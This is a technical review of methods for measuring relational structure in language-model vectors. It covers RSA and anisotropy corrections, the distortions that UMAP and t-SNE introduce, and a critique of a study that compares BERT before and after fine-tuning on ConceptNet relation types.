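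They prove that shifting a code along a symmetry of the stimuli never affects how well it can support a task that respects the symmetry, but the inner products stay the same only if the shift amounts to a rotation or reflection of the vectors. The effect also appeared in 1,000 networks trained to compress and reconstruct a handwritten Japanese character at 180 different angles. Among networks with 15 active units, the network's arbitrary offset correlated at 0.76 with the similarity between its vectors for two images 25° apart, but at only 0.03 with its reconstruction error. The effect shrinks when many units with broad, overlapping responses cover the circle.

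Concept pairs such as (wheel, car) have no comparable symmetry. The result would matter more if a researcher compared how two models arrange concepts that form a cycle, such as the months. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not think this sensitivity is always a fault, since a researcher may want to know which of several equivalent codes a network uses.

### Dominant dimensions in transformers

Vectors for unrelated words in a transformer often point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2 between vectors sampled from the final layer.

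A high average does not by itself ruin an RSA score. Suppose that every vector contains the same large component of length $c$, and that $u$ and $v$ are what remains of two vectors without it. Their cosine distance is then approximately

$$\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2c^2}$$

All the distances are tiny, but they have nearly the same order as squared Euclidean distances, and Spearman's rho uses only the order.

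Coordinates that are both large and highly variable distort cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five such coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four transformers. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing one of the 768 coordinates changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero barely altered the predictions of the early models GPT-2 and XLNet, although the mismatch between the coordinates' size and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

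These figures come from random words in running text. In a study of [CLS] vectors, every item is in the first position, so a coordinate that only marks this position would be roughly constant and would distort comparisons between items less. Researchers therefore need to check for dominant coordinates in the same vectors they compare.

Newer models differ widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions held 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and the variance was spread over hundreds of directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in four languages. In two Gemma 3 models, a single coordinate made up 84–93% of the squared length of these directions. Setting it to zero lowered the average cosine similarity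 between languages from 0.96 to 0.64 in the 4-billion-parameter model. But removing the coordinate from the steering vectors changed how often they flipped a sentence between positive and negative by only about half a percentage point. The Qwen and Llama models in the same study had no comparable problem.

A coordinate that is irrelevant to negation may still have another function in the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small language models with a separate, protected channel for their answers. Training recreated the extreme values inside that channel, which suggests that they serve a purpose. Researchers can justify removing such a coordinate from a measurement of relation type without assuming that the model could work without it.

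There are several common corrections, each with its own assumption about what is irrelevant.

| Correction | Operation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract the average vector | What all items share is irrelevant |
| Standardising | Centre, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | The relative sizes of the coordinates are irrelevant |
| Removing top components | Centre, then delete the directions with the most variance | Those directions contain nothing of interest |
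| Whitening | Centre, then give every direction equal variance and remove correlations | The relative sizes of all directions are irrelevant |

Centring changes cosine distances but not Euclidean ones, and it leaves high-variance coordinates in place. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring helped little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising worked best in their tests. It brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in all layers except BERT's early ones, and it removed an apparent decline in quality in the models' later layers.

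Whitening replaces each vector $x$ with

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates vary together. Other whitening matrices exist, but *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) gives the condition that all of them meet, $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. Distances depend only on this product, so the choice of whitening matrix has no effect on RSA. Euclidean distance after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance, with the variation among all items taking the place of noise.

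The estimate of $\Sigma$ has to come from a large separate sample. If a researcher whitened 300 concept pairs, each with 768 coordinates, using only the variation among those pairs, every pair would normally end up at exactly the same distance from every other. Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples from Wikipedia text. On a standard test of word similarity, whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 and BERT's from 0.56 to 0.66. On a test of sentence similarity, however, BERT's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.58. They also applied whitening to 70 tests of social bias based on cosine similarity. Twelve results lost significance and ten gained it, so anisotropy can create or conceal an apparent association.

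These corrections do little to reveal a relation encoded in very few coordinates. In the 768-coordinate example, standardising raises rho to only about 0.05 and whitening to about 0.035, because hundreds of unrelated coordinates still outnumber the ones that encode the relation. The corrections can also remove a real effect. If fine-tuning made relation type the largest source of variation, deleting the top components would remove the structure the researcher was looking for. Reporting scores before and after correction would reveal this.

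### High scores from correlated properties

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of taxonomic, part-whole and functional pairs. The second word is a noun in the taxonomic and part-whole pairs, and a verb form such as *cooking* in the functional pairs. A model that groups pairs only by the word class of the second word, with distances that otherwise vary at random, would mix taxonomic and part-whole pairs completely. It would still score 0.54 for relation type, two thirds of the ceiling.

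The score is high because two pairs with the same relation type always share a word class, so all the within-relation distances are small. Two thirds of the between-relation distances are large because they are between noun pairs and verb-form pairs. Shuffling the relation labels would not reveal this problem, because the labels are in fact related to the distances.

A control matrix for word class solves the problem in this case because it reduces the partial correlation for relation type to zero. But it fails when word class and relation type coincide completely. If the dataset contained only part-whole and functional pairs, the control matrix would be identical to the hypothesis matrix and the partial correlation would be undefined.

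Researchers can prevent this with a crossed design, in which every relation type occurs with every value of the other property. The functional pairs could include (lamp, illumination), with a noun as the second word. The taxonomic pairs could include (whispering, speaking), and the part-whole pairs could include (chewing, eating). Word length, frequency and concreteness need the same treatment, and concreteness is a particular concern in comparisons with human judgements.

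Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, combine a crossed design with a model of many properties at once. Their 7,700 artificial sentences vary the position of a relative clause independently of its grammatical type, and they describe each sentence by 12 features. For every pair of sentences, they record the difference on each feature in a vector $D^F_{ij}$. They then predict the distance between the model's vectors as

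$$\hat D_{ij} = \sqrt{(D^F_{ij})^\top W D^F_{ij}}$$

and choose the weights $W$ to make the Spearman correlation with the real distances as high as possible. A feature's importance is the fall in that correlation on held-out sentences when the researchers shuffle the feature's distances. Across 43 language models, the correlation was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones.

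A study of relation types could treat relation, topic, word class and frequency as competing features in the same way. It would still need a balanced dataset, because if two features nearly coincide, shuffling one has little effect while the other remains, and both can appear less important than they are. The features must also include the property responsible for the distances.

Correlated features do not always make RSA misleading. In experiments on image networks, Hermann and Lampinen found that RSA was most sensitive to the feature a network had been trained to output, even when another feature was fairly strongly correlated with it. This result is less reassuring for pretrained language models, which have not been trained to output relation labels.

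### When dominance is the right question

RSA's low scores for readable information are a problem only if researchers treat the score as a measure of everything a model encodes. The claim that relation type organises a model's vectors can also mean that relation type is one of the main influences on which items are close together, and RSA tests this version of the claim directly. In the 768-coordinate example, a score of 0.012 is correct because relation type has almost no influence on the distances. A gap between probe accuracy and RSA, such as the one Gawin reports for BERT, may therefore be a real property of the vectors.

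*Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) explains that probe accuracy, too, can miss differences between representations. A classifier may separate A from B, and C from D, with 100% accuracy even if A and B are much further apart than C and D. Measuring the distances would reveal this difference.

The features that dominate a network's vectors are often important to what it does. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues note that their two-task networks resembled the easy-task networks because they shared a computation. But researchers may wrongly conclude from such a resemblance that the network computes nothing else. Causal experiments only partly guard against this mistake, because researchers usually intervene on features that an earlier analysis found.

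Dominance also affects what new classifiers learn from a network's vectors. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors of networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature. When both features predicted the new label strongly and equally well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, even though the vectors contained both. If topic dominates a language model's vectors in the same way, a classifier trained on examples where topic and relation type both predict the label may rely mostly on topic.

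## What UMAP pictures preserve and what they distort

Researchers often accompany a similarity score with a picture of the vectors, commonly made with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP places each item in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances among several hundred vectors, so UMAP distorts most of the long ones. A picture with one cluster per relation type is therefore evidence about which concept pairs are neighbours, but weak evidence about how far apart the relation types are.

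### From distances to a graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, divide the method into building a graph and drawing it. The user chooses a distance, such as cosine distance, and a number of neighbours *k*, which the software calls n_neighbors. UMAP finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each item $x_i$ and gives each neighbour $x_j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

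Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always has weight 1. UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each item so that the weights of its *k* nearest neighbours add up to $\log_2 k$. Items outside these *k* neighbours have weight 0.

If *k* is 4 and an item's neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. The weights are the same for an item in a crowded region with neighbours at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and for an isolated item with neighbours at 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. The graph keeps the relative spacing of each item's neighbours but not how near they are.

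The weight from $x_i$ to $x_j$ can differ from the weight in the other direction, so UMAP combines them:

$$\bar w_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$$

Another version of *UMAP* interprets $w_{ij}$ as the probability that a link exists from $x_i$ to $x_j$. The combined weight is then the probability that a link exists in at least one direction, so weights of 0.54 and 0.30 combine to 0.68.

### From the graph to a picture

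UMAP defines the similarity of two points $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the picture as

$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on a setting called min_dist. UMAP fits them to a curve that stays at 1 up to that distance and then falls exponentially. With min_dist at 0.1, *a* is about 1.58 and *b* about 0.90, so the similarity is 0.39 for points 1 unit apart and 0.03 for points 5 units apart. UMAP then looks for positions that minimise the cross-entropy between the graph and the picture:

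$$C = \sum_{i<j}\left[\bar w_{ij}\log\frac{\bar w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1-\bar w_{ij})\log\frac{1-\bar w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term penalises linked items that are far apart in the picture, and the second penalises unlinked items that are close together.

Calculating every term would be slow, so UMAP uses samples. It selects links with a probability equal to their weight and pulls the point at one end towards the point at the other. After each pull, it pushes the point it moved away from a few randomly chosen points, which it treats as unlinked to that point. The steps gradually shrink to zero. The procedure finds only a local minimum, so a different starting layout can lead to a different picture.

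### What the settings change

The most important setting is n_neighbors, because it changes the graph itself. Small values capture fine detail but tend to break the data into many pieces, while large values average the detail away. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with a small value on random points spread evenly through a cube, it drew clumps that came only from chance variation in the sampling. In a small dataset, a large value can link groups that are actually separate. With 10 concept pairs per relation type and n_neighbors at 15, every pair must have neighbours of other types, however well separated the types are.

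Changing min_dist does not alter the graph, only how close together neighbouring points appear in the picture. McInnes and colleagues regard it as largely a matter of appearance.

UMAP normally calculates the points' starting positions, called the initialisation, from the graph. This gives faster and more stable results than random starting positions. The choice matters most when the graph consists of separate pieces. No link pulls these pieces towards each other, so their relative positions depend on where they started and on the random pushes.

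UMAP uses random sampling, and its fast search for neighbours also involves chance, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds give different pictures. McInnes and colleagues compared pictures of subsamples with a picture of the full dataset of one million cells, and found UMAP considerably more stable than t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. But they advise care with fewer than 500 items, because UMAP's approximations can then produce poor pictures.

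### Why gaps and sizes are not distances

If two clusters share no links, moving them further apart in the original space does not change the graph. The gap between them in the picture comes from UMAP pushing unlinked points apart, and this push weakens quickly with distance. As two points move from 5 to 10 units apart in the picture, their similarity falls only from 0.03 to 0.01, so doubling the gap has little effect on UMAP's objective *C*. A picture may therefore show part-whole pairs twice as far from functional pairs as from taxonomic pairs even if the original vectors have no such pattern.

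The size and density of a cluster are equally unreliable because $\sigma_i$ rescales the distances around each item. A tight cluster and a loose one with the same number of items tend to cover similar areas in the picture. The documentation for umap-learn, the standard software, lists evenly spread data among the method's assumptions. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes densMAP, a version designed to preserve differences in density.

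Outliers are also hard to recognise. UMAP gives the link from each item to its nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however distant that neighbour is, and the combined weight is then also 1. UMAP therefore pulls an outlier towards its nearest neighbour as strongly as it pulls any two items together.

UMAP pictures sometimes reflect the broad arrangement of the data. McInnes and colleagues point to a picture of handwritten digits in which the similar digits 4, 7 and 9 are near one another. But they suggest considering other methods when the broad arrangement is the main interest. They also warn that UMAP's axes have no meaning, whereas the axes in principal component analysis (PCA) are the directions of greatest variance.

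### Proofs that t-SNE exaggerates and hides structure

t-SNE also draws points so that near neighbours stay together. It converts the distances from $x_i$ into probabilities,

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

and sets $\sigma_i$ according to the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show what follows from this formula. Adding a constant *c* to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so t-SNE has exactly the same solutions as before.

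The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each item, let *A* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *B* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's score is $(B-A)/\max(A,B)$, and the silhouette score is the average over all items. It is near 1 for compact clusters that are far apart and near 0 when distances within and between clusters are about equal. As *c* grows, all the distances become nearly equal and the data's silhouette score approaches 0, but the picture does not change. For two clusters of equal size, the same picture, with a perfect silhouette score of 1, is optimal for datasets with scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

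Nearly identical data can also produce very different pictures. Any two pictures that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In the proof's datasets, all the points are nearly the same distance apart, which is common in high-dimensional data.

A single added point can hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove this for a perplexity of 1, where one extra point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of at least 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters. They found a similar effect in experiments at ordinary settings. They drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the average of all 400. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most other points, and the two clusters disappeared from the picture.

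The last proof shows that in a large dataset, t-SNE can't draw an outlier further from the other points than about 3.3 times the width they span, however extreme it is in the original data. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

One of their tests used vectors that the language model RoBERTa had produced for 2,225 news articles on five topics. Adding 220 disruptive points halved the picture's silhouette score, but adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact.

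### How far the argument applies to UMAP

Bergam and colleagues studied UMAP through experiments, without proofs. UMAP produced similar clusters for real cell data and for an altered version with far weaker separation, although the clusters changed position. It was also extremely unstable when all distances were nearly equal. A single disruptive point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could still change the clusters' shapes considerably.

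The weight formula explains part of this. UMAP subtracts $\rho_i$ from each distance and divides by $\sigma_i$, so shifting or scaling every distance by a constant leaves the graph unchanged. The altered cell data had a constant added to the *squared* distances, which is not quite the same.

With cosine distance, UMAP can exaggerate separation so much that it builds the same graph for barely separated relation types as for well-separated ones. Suppose each concept pair's vector gains its own component, at right angles to everything else, that makes up 99% of the new vector's squared length. Every cosine distance *d* becomes 0.99 + 0.01*d*. Distances of 0.2 within a relation type and 0.6 between types become 0.992 and 0.996, and the silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.004, but the UMAP graph doesn't change.

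An RSA score based on Spearman's rho would not change either, because the distances keep their order. Suppose the relation code in the earlier 768-coordinate example were ten times as large. Relation type would then account for 8% of the variance, and rho would be about 0.76, close to Gawin's 0.77 for fine-tuned BERT. With 100 pairs of each type, nearly all of an item's 15 nearest neighbours would share its type, so UMAP would normally draw three clean clusters. Yet the average distance within a type would be only 6% shorter than the average distance between types, and the silhouette score would be 0.06. A high rho and clean clusters can therefore occur together even when the separation is small.

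The clusters are still real, in that neighbours share a relation type, and a model might be able to use that fact. Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring a constant added to every distance can even help, since noise in many dimensions may add a similar amount to each. But the white space between the clusters does not measure their separation.

### Separating the graph from the drawing

Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a way to find errors that arise in the drawing step. They compare the graph with the labels before UMAP draws anything. An item's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to items with the same label:

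$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{\sum_{j\,:\,\text{same label}} \bar w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} \bar w_{ij}}$$

With three equally common relation types, links made at random would give a precision of about a third.

Recall measures whether items with the same label are connected in the graph. Strict recall is the share of the other items with the same label that an item links to directly. Loose recall also counts those it can reach through a chain of links between items with that label. If a cluster has high loose recall but appears in two pieces, the drawing has probably split it. If loose recall is low, the graph itself is fragmented, and n_neighbors may be too small.

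Van der Hoorn and colleagues applied this check to 19,029 nerve fibres in eight classes, with n_neighbors at 15. In one UMAP picture, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. The divided class had very high recall, and it appeared in one piece in another run with the same settings, so the split was an artefact. The two classes were close together in both pictures, and somewhat lower precision at their border confirmed that they were also close in the graph. The same check would suit Gawin's plots of BERT, in which the functional pairs form a split cluster.

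Neither measure tests whether the graph itself is accurate, so they can detect a cluster that the drawing has split, but not a gap that the local scaling has exaggerated. In the 768-coordinate example with the enlarged code, precision would be almost 1 even though the silhouette score is 0.06.

### Checks in two language-model studies

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP to study how a small two-layer model develops during training. They described each of 260,000 text fragments by 16 numbers, one per attention head. These numbers measure how changes to a head's weights relate to the prediction of the next token, so the pictures do not show the model's ordinary internal vectors. The published pictures use an n_neighbors of 45, but the researchers also drew versions with values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did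 not appear in all of them. Varying min_dist from 0 to 0.5 made no substantial difference.

Wang and colleagues examined a protruding group in the UMAP plot, made up of space characters that follow other spaces. To check it without UMAP, they averaged the original 16 numbers for different counts of preceding spaces, and the averages changed as the count rose. A plot of the first three principal components did not show the group, although the first two alone accounted for about 98% of the variance. The researchers conclude that the relevant differences lie in smaller components. A linear plot can therefore miss structure that UMAP shows.

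Their rule protects well against clumps caused by sampling noise, which tend to appear only at small values of n_neighbors. It does not protect against exaggerated gaps, because adding a constant to all the distances leaves the graph unchanged at every value of n_neighbors. The rule may also discard small but real groups, because large values merge them with their surroundings.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* relies mainly on classical scaling, which chooses coordinates so that straight-line distances in the picture approximate the original ones. UMAP serves as a supplementary check. For each layer, the researchers tried between 3 and 12 neighbours and kept the setting with the highest trustworthiness, a score defined as

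$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_i}\bigl(r_i(j)-k\bigr)$$

The set $U_i$ contains the false neighbours of item *i*, which are among its *k* nearest in the picture but not in the original space. The rank $r_i(j)$ is 1 for the item's nearest original neighbour, 2 for the next and so on, so false neighbours that are farther away in the original space lower the score more. A score of 1 means there are no false neighbours.

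Choosing settings this way does not use the emotion labels, so it does not favour the grouping the researchers expected. But trustworthiness counts only false neighbours. If UMAP split a cluster into two large pieces, every item's neighbours in the picture could still be genuine, and the score could stay at 1.

The study then compared the layouts with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, and tested the match against shuffled emotion labels. The two methods agreed on the general pattern but not on every layer. In Gemma-2-9B, 41 of 42 layers matched the ratings significantly with UMAP and 36 with classical scaling. In Mistral-7B, 10 of 32 layers did with UMAP and 17 with classical scaling. McInnes and colleagues advise care when using UMAP on fewer than 500 items, and these layouts contained at most a few dozen emotions, so it makes sense that UMAP was not the main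 evidence.

### When no clusters appear

A picture without clusters is also weak evidence. In the original 768-coordinate example, a classifier identifies every item's relation type correctly, but only slightly more than a third of an item's neighbours share its type, so UMAP would draw the three types thoroughly mixed. If the vectors mostly reflect topic, UMAP may instead draw a small cluster for each topic, with (wheel, car) beside (car, vehicle), even if relation type separates the pairs within each cluster.

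A shared arrangement is even easier to miss, because UMAP has no reason to draw the two domains in the same shape or orientation.

Labels sometimes do not correspond to clusters. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined 735 sensor recordings of six human activities. Only one activity was well separated, with 97% of its link weight going to its own label. The others formed two mixed groups, one of three activities and one of two. Similarly, a model could separate functional pairs from everything else but mix taxonomic pairs with part-whole pairs. Reporting the precision for each label would show this more clearly than saying that the picture has no clusters.

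### A procedure for using a picture

1. State the claim before drawing anything. "Part-whole pairs mostly have part-whole neighbours" is a claim that a UMAP picture can illustrate. "Part-whole pairs are far from functional pairs" is not.
2. Measure separation in the original space with a silhouette score as well as an RSA score, and compare both with the results for shuffled labels.
3. Draw the picture with several values of n_neighbors and several seeds, and compare it with PCA or classical scaling. If a cluster splits in some pictures but not in others, check its recall in the graph.
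4. Colour the same points with shuffled relation labels, to see how much agreement between colours and clusters arises by chance. If the real labels helped to choose the settings, repeat that choice with the shuffled ones. Recolouring cannot show whether the clusters themselves are spurious, so also shuffle each coordinate separately among the items and draw the result. Any clusters in that picture come from the method or from single coordinates.

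## BERT before and after training on relation labels

Gawin's study of BERT followed an experiment on a newer model, gpt-4o-mini. In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) showed this small commercial model from OpenAI examples of several unnamed relations and asked which relation matched a new pair of concepts. They measured agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.385 when the model chose among five relations and 0.094 when it chose among all the relations. For 13 relations, the model answered "is a" more often than the correct relation. Gawin suspected that models were relying on surface cues, and turned to BERT to examine its internal vectors directly.

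### The data and the experiment

The concept pairs come from ConceptNet, a public network of everyday knowledge that joins words and phrases with over 21 million labelled links (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016, *ConceptNet 5.5*). The links come from volunteers' statements, online games, Wiktionary and expert-made resources such as the lexical database WordNet. Gawin took 400 pairs from each of nine labels and grouped the labels into three relation types, giving 1,200 pairs of each type and 3,600 in all. The examples below are from ConceptNet's documentation, *Relations*.

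| Relation type | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is-a | car → vehicle |
| | defined-as | peace → absence of war |
| | distinct-from | red ↔ blue |
| Part-whole | part-of | gearshift → car |
| | has-a | bird → wing |
| | made-of | bottle → plastic |
| Functional | used-for | bridge → cross water |
| | causes | exercise → sweat |
| | capable-of | knife → cut |

BERT received each pair as "CONCEPT1 [SEP] CONCEPT2", where [SEP] is BERT's marker for separating two passages. Gawin used 70% of the pairs (2,520) for training and kept 30% (1,080) for testing. For the pretrained model, he trained a logistic regression probe on the frozen [CLS] vectors. For the fine-tuned model, he trained all of BERT's weights together with a classifier to predict the three relation types. He then compared the [CLS] vectors of each model with a 0/1 hypothesis matrix, using cosine distance and Spearman's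 rho.

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| F1, functional | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| F1, part-whole | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| F1, taxonomic | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| RSA score | 0.04 | 0.77 |

F1 combines the share of a classifier's predictions of a type that are correct with the share of that type's pairs that it finds. Functional pairs were the easiest to identify both before and after fine-tuning.

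In the fine-tuned model, the RSA score climbs steeply from layer 5, passes 0.7 by layer 8 and stays above 0.75 from layer 9 to layer 12. The UMAP plots also change. The three relation types are thoroughly mixed in the pretrained model but form visible groups with some overlap after fine-tuning, when the functional pairs fall into two separate clusters.

As a control, Gawin shuffled the relation labels among the pairs and trained a classifier on the shuffled labels. Its accuracy fell to about one third, which is chance for three equally common types. A UMAP plot of the pretrained vectors also showed no grouping by these labels.

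### The case for induced schemata

Gawin concludes that relational schemata (abstract templates for types of relation) do not emerge from pretraining but that supervised training can induce them. The fine-tuned model supports this argument best as a check on the method. The score of 0.04 before fine-tuning could, on its own, mean that [CLS] vectors cannot hold relational structure, that cosine distance cannot detect it or that ConceptNet's labels are too noisy. But the same architecture, distance measure and labels gave a score of 0.77 after fine-tuning, so none of the three prevents a high score.

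The probe rules out the explanation that pretrained BERT has no information about relation type. The model has the information but does not use it to group pairs, which Gawin describes as performance without competence. He thinks the probe succeeds by picking up associations between particular words and particular relations. He compares the effect of fine-tuning with theories of human learning in which children form relational categories through guided attention and explicit examples. He also predicts that models trained only on co-occurrence patterns will probably fail at tasks such as analogy and causal reasoning, but the experiment includes no such tasks.

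### The size of the two scores

The fine-tuned model scores 0.77, which is 94% of its ceiling of 0.82. After fine-tuning, a randomly chosen distance within a relation type is smaller than a randomly chosen distance between types about 97% of the time, so the relation types are even more cleanly separated than the raw score suggests.

BERT's score is 5% of the ceiling before training on relation labels and 52% after. Gawin writes that, in pretrained BERT, pairs of the same type were no more similar to each other than to other pairs. This is slightly too strong, because the model's distances do reflect relation type, or something correlated with it, very weakly. He reports no permutation test, but we can approximate one. For 3,600 items in three equal classes, shuffled labels give scores with a standard deviation of at most about 0.0004, so the pretrained score of 0.04 is about 100 standard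 deviations above chance. With only the 1,080 test pairs, it would still be about 30 standard deviations above chance.

In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, where a classifier could identify relation type perfectly, a score of 0.04 would mean that relation type accounted for about 0.3% of the variance. If only ten directions varied instead of hundreds, it would account for 2% to 3%.

Gawin accepts that the information is present, and calls it latent. The inference from a lack of clustering to "association without abstraction" is disputed. An abstract part-whole signal that applied equally to wheels and petals, but accounted for 1% of the variance, could produce the same probe result and RSA score as a collection of cues about individual words.

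### Whether [CLS] is the right place to look

*BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, states in a footnote that the final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. The vector was pretrained on next-sentence prediction, which BERT learned to do with 97–98% accuracy. *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020) describes this task as semantically shallow and often solvable by checking whether the two passages share words. Two bare phrases such as *wheel* and *car* are also unlike the running text BERT was trained on.

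The probe's 79% accuracy shows that the [CLS] vector still contains useful information about these inputs. But the comparison is hard to interpret because fine-tuning rewarded BERT for putting relation type into this vector. Fine-tuning could have created new relational structure, or moved existing structure into [CLS] from the vectors for the two concepts. Gawin measured only [CLS], so his experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

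The layer-by-layer results have a similar gap. Gawin describes computing an RSA score for every layer of both models but reports the curve only for the fine-tuned one. If pretrained BERT had a higher score in its middle layers, relational structure would have emerged in pretraining and faded by the final layer. Only the embedding layer could not show this, because the [CLS] vector is the same for every input before attention is applied, so all the distances are zero and the correlation is undefined.

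Without any relation training, researchers could test representations other than [CLS] by averaging the vectors for the two concepts, or by putting each pair into a sentence such as "The wheel and the car are related". The sentence should not name the relation, or the vectors would reflect the experimenter's wording. Low scores from all of these tests would greatly strengthen Gawin's claim about pretraining, while a high score from any of them would limit the claim to [CLS].

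Gawin also does not report standardising the vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel found dominant coordinates in BERT, so standardising is an obvious check on a score near zero.

### Word class and phrase length in ConceptNet

Many functional pairs differ in form from pairs of the other two types. *Assessing the Difficulty of Classifying ConceptNet Relations in a Multi-Label Classification Setting* (Becker, Staniek and colleagues, 2019) lists typical phrases for the 14 most frequent labels in the crowd-sourced part of ConceptNet. Five of those labels are among Gawin's nine.

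| Label | First concept | Second concept | Words per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| is-a | noun phrase | noun phrase | 1.78 |
| has-a | noun phrase | noun phrase | 1.96 |
| used-for | noun phrase | verb phrase | 1.95 |
| capable-of | noun phrase | verb phrase | 1.89 |
| causes | noun or verb phrase | noun or verb phrase | 2.10 |

Average length is a poor cue, since *has-a* and *used-for* pairs are almost equally long. Word class is much better, because a classifier that used only whether the second concept was a verb phrase would identify most *used-for* and *capable-of* pairs. This fits the higher F1 for functional pairs.

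Word class cannot explain all of the results, however. Even if word class separated functional pairs perfectly, a classifier using it alone would have to guess between taxonomic and part-whole pairs, and its accuracy would be 67%. The probe reached 79%. Clustering by word class alone gives an RSA score of at most 0.54, as in the earlier example, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.77. The probe's accuracy and the model's score both require some information that distinguishes taxonomic from part-whole pairs.

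Clean clustering by the word class of the second concept would have given the pretrained model's [CLS] vectors a relation-type score of 0.54 if all the *causes* pairs ended in verb phrases, and 0.24 if they all ended in noun phrases. The actual score was 0.04, so unless Gawin's sample was very different from the data that Becker and colleagues describe, the vectors did not cluster by word class either. Yet BERT clearly distinguishes nouns from verbs, and Gawin cites evidence that its early layers capture grammatical features, so a low RSA score on these vectors is weak evidence that BERT lacks a category.

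Differences in form could also explain why the functional pairs split into two clusters after fine-tuning. The first concept in *used-for* and *capable-of* pairs is a thing, such as a bridge or a knife, whereas ConceptNet defines *causes* as a relation between two events, such as *exercise* and *sweat*. If this difference caused the split, one cluster should consist mainly of *causes* pairs and contain about a third of the functional pairs. Colouring the same plot by the nine original labels would test this. Verb inflection could also explain the split. Speer and colleagues explain that version 5.5 stopped reducing words to their dictionary forms, so *drive* and *driving* are now separate entries. But *used-for* pairs alone contain both forms, as when ConceptNet links *hay* to *feed cattle* and *a toy car* to *pretending you have a real car*. The split could also be an artefact of UMAP's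 drawing step.

### Single words and noisy labels

Gawin made sure that no test pair had appeared in training, but two different pairs can share a concept. If (bottle, plastic) is in the training set and (bag, plastic) is in the test set, a classifier can learn that *plastic* in second place means *made-of* without considering how a bag is related to plastic. The shuffled-label control shows that the classifier learned something real about the labels, but it cannot detect this shortcut. Shuffling breaks both the link between *plastic* and *made-of* and any link between the label and an abstract relation, so accuracy would fall to chance whichever one the classifier had learned.

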